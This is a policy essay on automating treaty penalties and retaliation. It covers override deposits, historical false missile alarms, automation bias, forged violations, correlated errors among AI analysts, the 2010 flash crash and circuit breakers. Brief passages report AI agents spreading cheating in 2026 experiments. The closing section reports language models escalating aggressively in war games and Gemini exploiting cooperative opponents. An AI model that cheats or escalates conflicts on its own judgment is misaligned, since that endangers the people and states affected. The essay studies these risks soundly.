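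Such a low threshold makes bluffing tempting. If nothing discourages false claims, leaders without a machine will also claim to have one. If B comes to believe that only one claim in ten is true, it will estimate the overall chance of retaliation at 19 percent and mobilise. A country that had given control to a machine would then run all the risks of doing so without deterring anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz note that getting caught in a bluff could make later claims less believable, but a leader facing defeat may not worry about the next crisis.

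The same lack of proof would weaken a ban on automated launch, because a country that cannot prove a machine controls its missiles would also struggle to prove the opposite. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that nuclear powers agree to such a ban, but they accept that compliance might be impossible to verify.

Automated treaty penalties are easier to check than automated launch systems. The parties can agree on inspections when they sign, and a state that intends to comply wants to know exactly what would trigger the penalty. With a smart contract, a rival can read the code and see the deposit, so the main doubt is whether the people who run the network might reverse the penalty, as happened with the DAO theft on Ethereum.

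### The override dilemma

An override protects against false alarms but weakens the threat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a machine that would disable a country's own military assets if that country struck first. They are unsure whether to include an override, because it might let a very powerful state escape punishment, but leaving it out could lead to "disastrous false positives."

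The owner benefits most from an override that nobody else knows about, because the threat then appears final but the owner can still correct a mistake. Rivals can work this out, so they have reason to suspect a hidden override even when none exists. Leaving out the override may therefore gain the owner little, while exposing everyone to the full danger of an error.

For penalties such as fines and embargoes, an override that costs money to use could ease the dilemma. Suppose that punishing a violator costs the owner 5, and that punishing an innocent state costs it a further 20 in compensation and lost goodwill. The owner can cancel any punishment by forfeiting a deposit of 10. It is then cheaper for the owner to let the punishment go ahead after a real violation (5 rather than 10) and to cancel it after a false alarm (10 rather than 25).

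The owner will rarely be certain whether the report is true. If it thinks the chance of a false report is *h*, it expects a punishment to cost 5 + 20*h*. It will therefore cancel the punishment when *h* is above 25 percent if the deposit is 10, or above 75 percent if the deposit is 20. A deposit below 5 would make the threat worthless because the owner would always cancel, and one above 25 would make the override useless because the owner would never cancel. Treaty negotiators could therefore set the deposit according to how much doubt should stop a punishment.

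The deposit would work only if the owner is harmed by a mistake. A state that does not mind harming an innocent rival will let mistaken punishments go ahead. The deposit would also fail for nuclear retaliation, because losing it could never be as bad for a government as a nuclear war. Leaders would always give up the deposit to cancel the launch, and an attacker could count on that.

Giving the override to a neutral arbitrator would avoid some of these problems, as long as the violator cannot bribe or frighten the arbitrator. The punishment would not harm the arbitrator, who would therefore have less reason to cancel it.

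### Proving restraint

A threat works only if the target believes both that it will be punished if it refuses and that it will be safe if it complies. Convincing a target of both is difficult, a problem that the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma" in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion*. Steps that make a threat more severe or more believable tend to make the promise of safety less believable. Targets may then conclude that they are "damned if they do and damned if they don't." Pauly considers this a major reason why strong states so often fail to get their way. They succeed only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*. The article *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether a target believes it will be safe depends on the threatening state's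 power and reputation for restraint.

Automation can help with assurance by making punishment more predictable. If a machine follows a published rule and makes few mistakes, the target knows what will set off the punishment, and no official can add new demands halfway through. But a machine that forces its owner to punish violations does not stop the owner from punishing a state that has complied. Officials can still order an embargo or an air strike by hand. To provide assurance, a state would have to separately bind itself not to punish states that comply.

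Patell and Guest examine what such a commitment might look like for the United States. They imagine that American companies or agencies develop AI so powerful that the country could threaten its rivals' survival. Those rivals might start a war to prevent this, even if the United States had no intention of threatening them. They ask how the United States could prove that it would hold back.

Sunk costs are of little use here, although they can show resolve in Sawada and colleagues' model. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does, because it wants time to become dominant. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would accept, and its rival would learn nothing about its intentions.

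Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighed the gains from domination. But a state with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation abroad, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. AI could also make the state so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would look trivial later. And the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office before they had to keep it.

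Patell and Guest suggest several measures that governments could start on now, such as stronger congressional control over the use of force and AI systems with instructions to respect other countries' sovereignty. They also sketch three more speculative devices:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked the rival.
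- **Active shields.** Weapons could contain locks that open only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to check the locks and also make sure that most of the American arsenal had them. A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered another country's airspace, since it would only have to know where it was and not who had started the war.
- **Automatic degradation.** A switch could cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The United States would in effect be giving a machine the authority to punish its own government.

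None of these devices would be enough to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and American hostility, but a rival may be uncertain about both. Suppose that it would lose 100 if the United States crushed it and 20 by starting a preventive war. It has a reason to attack first only if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 20 percent. If it is sure that the United States will become dominant, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of the United States abusing that power is below 20 percent. If it sees only a 30 percent chance of American dominance, it can hold back even if it thinks a dominant United States would be 66 percent likely to abuse its power. Patell and Guest therefore expect modest measures to be more useful than they first appear, especially if several are combined.

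Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the devices today, because they would limit its sovereignty, and they do not find it obvious that it should. The country could also evade automatic degradation by building new systems without the switch. The larger the penalty, the more the United States would need to know that nobody could trigger it dishonestly, because a rival that forged evidence of an American first strike could shut down the data centres without attacking them.

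## Can a machine tell a violation from an error?

If a machine monitored many sites and real violations were rare, ordinary sensor errors could lead it to punish an innocent state, even if no one forged evidence.

Suppose a treaty body checks 100 sites every day, and each check has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm. That makes 36,500 checks and about 3.65 false alarms a year. If a real violation happens once every ten years and the sensors always detect it, there are 0.1 real alarms a year. About 97 percent of alarms are therefore false, despite the low error rate per check. Review by careful officials would not be enough to solve this. If they acted on nine in ten true alarms and two in ten false ones, about 89 percent of punishments would still fall on innocent states.

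A better remedy is to act only when two different sensors report the same site on the same day. If their errors are independent, they will raise a false alarm together about once in 2,700 years, and fewer than 1 percent of joint alarms will be false. But a power cut, an earthquake or a bad software update can cause false alarms in both sensors at once. The table shows what happens if some of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other.

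| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.65 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Two sensors, 1% of errors shared | 0.037 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Two sensors, 10% of errors shared | 0.37 | 0.1 | 79% |

The false share would stay below 1 percent only if no more than about one error in 5,700 had a shared cause. Operators could not confirm that from experience, because each sensor would take more than 1,500 years to produce 5,700 false alarms.

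Successful deterrence raises the false share by making real violations rarer. If the threat of punishment cut them to one a century, the false share in the third row would rise from 27 to 79 percent.

### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Missile warning systems have had to distinguish attacks from errors for decades. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the American senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the alarms over 18 months. Duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. Four cases went to senior commanders, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. The sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat.

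One of the four cases began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom's White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) recorded that one of three West Coast radars had indicated a submarine missile launch "with high confidence".

Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this made a local fault look unlikely. But the screens agreed only because they all showed NORAD's data. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

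Real land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles less. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers had noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six. His account is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). But according to a later summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

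Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure after months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

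The next serious alarm came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, the chip began changing some zeros to twos. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

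Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the command posts' screens showed different data. The alert lasted about half an hour. Engineers then installed a software patch to catch the error, but it failed when the fault returned three days later. The faulty chip cost 46 cents. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later testified that fixing it, along with NORAD's testing procedures and facilities, cost more than 16 million dollars.

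One of these alarms nearly reached the president. According to former CIA director Robert Gates, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him of about 250 missiles, then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the alarm to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

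The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because the satellite had detected something real. Computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, had 10 minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. His crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and knew the new system might be unreliable, so he reported a false alarm.

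Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above an American missile base when the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up near the autumn equinox. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not blind both at once.

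Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in popular accounts, which credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, which would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's report. Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, their next step would have been the preliminary command, which did not order a launch.

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are weaker evidence for human judgement than they first appear, because a program that required satellites and radars to agree would also have rejected them. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have been harder to automate, because someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

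An incident from the mid-1970s supports keeping people involved. A malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one centre obeyed and the others recognised the mistake. Computers programmed to carry out the order would have put every centre on alert.

### How errors could combine

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study by Barrett, uses fault trees to trace how false signals could start a nuclear war. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works down through its possible causes, joining them with "and" if all of them must happen and with "or" if any one would be enough.

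In the early-warning tree, a mistaken launch requires sensors to give a false warning, officers to treat it as serious, and leaders to decide to launch. During a crisis, even a minor warning can become dangerous if officers need more time to resolve it than leaders have to decide. Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack removes many errors, but not those that arise outside the sensors, such as the chip fault, or those caused by a real event that both register as an attack.

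In the tree for Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, the false signal combines an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow with a loss of communications at about the same time. For the signal to lead to a launch, leaders must already have switched the system on, and the duty officer must let the launch go ahead. A meteoroid could produce the apparent explosion. About once a year, one explodes somewhere on Earth with the force of at least 20 kilotons of TNT. A cyberattack or a technical failure could cut the communications.

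A nuclear explosion and a communications failure are very unlikely to coincide if they are unrelated. If communications fail for a total of one hour a year, a randomly timed explosion has about a 1-in-8,800 chance of falling within that hour. But in one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists explode a nuclear bomb in Moscow, which sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's link to headquarters. One event satisfies both conditions, so the second adds almost no protection. An attack by another country, such as China, could do the same and lead Russia to retaliate against the United States.

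Full automation would remove the duty officer from the tree. If the officer would refuse to launch in half of these cases, removing the officer would double the risk. But an officer who has only the machine's two signals has little basis for refusing.

### When people trust the machine

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers operating the Patriot could have declined to fire.

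The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the system meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot battery also lacked a direct link to headquarters that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

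Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to a system could make officials more likely to trust it too much.

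In a second 2024 study, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether the people in an image were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. Neither study used trained officers, and nobody's life depended on the answers, but the Patriot crew made a similar mistake with real missiles.

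Petrov had reason to doubt his warning system, a kind of doubt that the Patriot crew's training discouraged. Podvig says the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped keep false alarms from escalating, because operators expected malfunctions. A more reliable machine would give its operators less practice in doubting it. If false alarms came once in 30 years, an officer might never see one. Commanders could simulate false alarms for practice, but simulated data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979. A Soviet radar unit set off a similar alarm in January 1978, when its commander ran training data for a visiting official without telling headquarters. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

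### Identifying the state responsible

Even a correct alarm can lead to punishment of the wrong state. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce this pattern, and a 1963 treaty had banned its members from testing there. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. But a panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree. A machine that treated the satellite's reading as proof of a test could not have determined from it which state was responsible.

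Investigators may find the people responsible for a cyberattack or a smuggled weapon without knowing whether a government sent them. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a private group's act generally counts as a state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Evidence of such a link often comes from informants and intercepted messages, which governments are reluctant to share with anyone, let alone feed into a system their rivals can inspect.

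### Measuring a breach and judging it

A machine should be best at judging violations that inspectors can count, but even these counts can depend on interpretation. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to a total of 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The two governments agreed on how many existed but disagreed about which ones the treaty covered. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. If these still counted, the United States was almost 100 over the limit.

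Measurements can also be wrong in the same direction every time. A treaty signed in 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shock waves, at first using a formula based on Nevada tests. But the rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the tests were consistent with the limit. More seismometers would not have corrected the error if seismologists had applied the same formula to all the readings.

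The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A program could count the breaches and perhaps apply a definition of "slight", but whether a breach was unintended depends on what the engineers had planned.

With other rules, measurement is easy, and whether something is a violation depends almost entirely on its purpose. A 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

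Sensor data may also lack the information needed to explain a reading. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that, according to Forden and colleagues, looked just like an American Trident missile in flight. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. An automatic system would need to receive every such notice and decide which ones to believe, since an attacker could falsely announce a research flight.

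### Faked violations

Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of the main clues. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. An automatic sanction based on the first technical match would have punished North Korea for an attack it had not carried out.

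Combining sensors protects much less against forgery than against accidental errors, because a forger can choose the moment and try to fool every sensor at once. In the worked example, fewer than 1 percent of joint alarms are false when two sensors have independent errors. If a third party successfully fakes one violation every ten years, that share rises to about half. Reducing accidental errors further would hardly lower it.

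Automatic punishment also gives outsiders a stronger reason to fake a violation. Normally a forger has to deceive the sensors and then persuade a government to act, while officials ask who would benefit. With an automatic penalty, deceiving the sensors is enough. For the same reason, the oracle that supplies a smart contract with outside data is an attractive target. Barrett considers terrorists who launch a rocket to imitate an attack or who break into warning systems. He cites earlier research that found a terrorist attack less likely than other events to trigger a false early warning, but thinks governments should still prepare for it.

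A forger could still get into a closed network. A virus can enter on a removable drive, as one did in 2008 when a foreign intelligence agency broke into classified American military systems. Forgeries can fool officials too, but if the punishment is an embargo, officials can take a week to look for them.

### The case for better sensors and AI analysts

Optimists can point out that engineers learned from the old failures. After 1980, NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, stopped using the attack format for its test messages and gave its officers a display of what they were sending to other command posts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable. It said that errors caused by unusual objects and flight paths that confuse a radar were harder to prevent, because "no system can be built to cover all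 exceptions."

AI could help by comparing each alarm with far more evidence than a duty officer could read. Suppose an AI system dismisses 99 in 100 false alarms and passes on 95 in 100 real ones. In the single-sensor example, 28 percent of the alarms it passes on would be false, compared with 97 percent of all alarms.

Sensors have also improved. In 2025 Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that an advanced seismic detector could recognise a buried explosion of only 1.7 tons 97 percent of the time. But its success rate fell to 37 percent when the signal overlapped with waves from an earthquake within about 250 kilometres. A state could try to hide a test by having a bomb ready and waiting for a nearby earthquake.

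For agreements on AI, signed records from flexHEG processors could replace indirect evidence such as a rise in electricity use. A valid signature is very unlikely to arise by accident. Signed records would leave less doubt about measurements, but the parties would still have to interpret the limit and protect the signing keys.

Using several AI analysts may add less protection than expected, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures among the dangers of using many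 AI agents together, along with mistaken commitments that the agents cannot easily undo. Errors could also spread from one analyst to the next, as cheating spread between AI agents in the 2026 experiments.

Rival states could reduce this problem by building their analysts separately, with different sensors and training data, and requiring them to agree. The errors would still not be fully independent, and a guilty state could program its own analyst never to agree. A neutral body would have to run at least one of the analysts, unless the parties let a single alarm start an automatic inspection and required stronger evidence before any penalty.

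## Do automatic responses escalate before people can stop them?

Even if sensors and AI analysts must agree before a system punishes a violation, they will sometimes report one that never happened. If the rival also has an automatic system, it may retaliate against the mistaken punishment, and the two systems could strike back at each other several times before anyone in either government has read the first report.

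Horowitz and colleagues separate two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it didn't intend because a machine fails or an officer errs. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing a rival's red line. They knew of no accidental war, and noted that past accidents had raised tensions without leading to escalation. But people decided how to respond to those accidents. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think the superpowers kept Cold War proxy conflicts from spreading partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide, and expect AI to shorten that time.

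### What follows one misreading

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of this problem. In each round, two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A and B both leave the choice to machines that start by cooperating and then copy the other side's last move, a strategy called tit for tat. In round 2 both machines cooperate, but B's machine wrongly records a defection by A.

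| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but misreads A | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

Each side finishes with 16 points instead of 18. The alternation continues until another misreading, which may restore cooperation or leave both machines defecting every time. If the machines are as likely to mistake a defection for cooperation as the reverse, they will eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each machine's average score is then 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are.

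If each machine ignores a random third of the defections it records, B's misreading has a one-in-three chance of triggering no punishment, and each punishment that does occur has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered. The chance that the feud is still going in round 6 is about 20 percent. Over the six rounds, the two sides together lose 1.6 points on average instead of 4. If the machines misread one move in 100, ignoring a third of defections raises the long-run average from 2.25 points to about 2.98.

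As with generous tit for tat earlier, each machine has to punish at least two defections in three to deter cheating. Misreadings leave it less room to forgive. Let *e* be the chance that a machine misreads a move, in either direction, and *g* the share of recorded defections that it forgives. Cheating does not pay as long as

(1 − 2*e*) × (1 − *g*) ≥ 2/3.

If the machines misread one move in 100, they can forgive about 32 percent of defections, so forgiving a third is slightly too generous. If they misread one move in ten, they can forgive only one defection in six, and if they misread one move in six, they cannot forgive any. Poor sensors therefore start more feuds and leave less room to end them through forgiveness.

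If A knows that its machine defected because of a fault, it can also restore cooperation by accepting B's reprisal without retaliating. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found in 1995 that this strategy, called contrite tit for tat, coped well with such faults. It suits accidental escalation, in which the state at fault can find out what happened. It does not help when B misreads A's actions, because A believes it kept the agreement and B believes A broke it. To settle that disagreement, they would need a shared record of what each had done.

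Punishments in this game never grow. If each side instead hits back 20 percent harder than the last blow, the tenth reply is more than six times as strong as the first blow. Two programs could reach that point in less than a second, while governments that took a month over each reply would need ten months, which would leave time for talks.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of automatic systems reacting to one another at high speed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Much of the action was in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarised the official report, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed the trading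 records. Together they give this sequence, in New York time:

- **2:30 p.m.** Worries about European debt have already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 percent. Waiting orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from 6 billion dollars in the morning to about 2.65 billion.
- **2:32.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aims to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
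- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, have accumulated about 3,300 contracts and now sell some 2,000 of them. Trading volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster. The E-mini falls about 3 percent.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** The high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent, and waiting orders to buy shrink to 58 million dollars.
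- **2:45:28.** A safeguard at the exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and begins to rise, although the fund's program keeps selling until 2:51.
- **3:08.** The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the fall.

The E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and then risen 6.4 percent in 23.

The fund's program sold more when volume rose, but much of that volume came from other computers trading the same contracts back and forth. A sanctions program could make a similar error if it based penalties on how hostile the other side's behaviour was, since some of that hostility would be a response to earlier penalties.

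None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. In a later version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Testing each program separately would probably have missed the danger. Deception may also have contributed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was.

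During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped because one automatic system interrupted the others. We can't be sure from one case that the pause caused the recovery, because the selling might have run out anyway, but the price began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses followed by coordinated reopenings.

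Uncoordinated stops did harm that afternoon. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to judge whether their data was wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. So many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no serious buyers or sellers. A few traded at a penny and others at 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled trades made more than 60 percent away from the earlier price, but let many smaller losses stand.

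### Trading halts and the rush to sell

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, pauses the whole market. American exchanges introduced halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 percent in one day. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

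The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, when a fall of only 4.5 percent stopped trading for half an hour. The market reopened, dropped again and closed for the day at about 7 percent down. Most observers concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. The flash crash then stopped just short of 10 percent without causing a halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012.

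The new thresholds had their first test when the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

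People were involved throughout each halt. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt began, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The exchange that runs the E-mini had no automatic link to the halt, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the news on the call, about a minute late. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays. The delays did little damage, but they show how much programs can do while people react to a warning they were expecting.

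The MWCB Working Group, made up of the exchanges and their advisers, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members were judging their own rules. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them. Prices fell further after all four halts, so they paused the decline but did not reverse it.

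Chen's larger objection is that a halt can encourage the panic it is supposed to prevent. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so some sell early when they expect one. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold and give others a reason to sell, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect in a mathematical model that compares the same market with and without a halt. The paper also reports that in the E-mini market from 2013 to 2020, trading increased, prices swung more widely and large falls became more likely as the market got closer to a threshold.

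China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. Both halts were triggered that day and again on 7 January, and the government suspended the rule on 8 January. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that had their own daily price limits. On one measure, the pull of those limits on share prices grew six-fold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold.

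Other researchers disagree. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between China's two thresholds. In the United States, WFE, the exchanges' industry association, reported that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds but drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, because the market has not fallen that far in a day since halts began. The question is hard to settle because markets approach a threshold only on days that are already turbulent. The case for a magnet effect is stronger where, as in China, the thresholds are low and close together and the second closes the market.

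### Could a sanctions threshold cause a rush?

A sanctions threshold would give banks, suppliers and governments a similar reason to hurry. Suppose an automatic rule will freeze a country's foreign accounts if the country exceeds a limit on AI computing. As its computing use nears the limit, foreign banks and suppliers have reason to leave before the freeze traps their money. Their departure would hurt the country before it had broken the agreement. Its government would want to stockpile imports and move its reserves abroad, and rivals might read those precautions as preparation for cheating.

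These are inferences from markets, and there is much less evidence from sanctions. One case suggests that economic pressure can hasten a war. When the United States cut off oil to Japan in 1941, Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its naval leaders argued that if war was coming they should fight before the oil ran down.

Chen advises regulators to set thresholds well outside a market's normal fluctuations, and to look for signs of disorder as well as falling prices. A treaty could likewise set its limit far above what a complying state would normally use, or require a second condition, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. But a higher limit permits more of the activity the treaty is meant to restrict.

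The comparison with markets fails in several ways. A trading halt stops people from acting, and because it applies to everyone, nobody needs to take it as an attack. A sanction is an action against one state, which may retaliate. Exchanges also have regulators behind them, can cancel trades afterwards, and could revise their thresholds as they gained experience, whereas the first mistake might destroy a treaty. The flash crash is good evidence that automatic systems can trigger one another, but the record of halts supports automating the power to stop a punishment much more than the power to start one.

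### War games with AI models

A government could let an AI model choose the response to a violation instead of using a fixed rule such as tit for tat. Researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated conflicts, though the models they tested are now long out of date. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

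In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had AI models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in tournaments that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, so they did very badly against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. Two governments that each left retaliation to an AI model could therefore get very different policies, depending on whose model they used.

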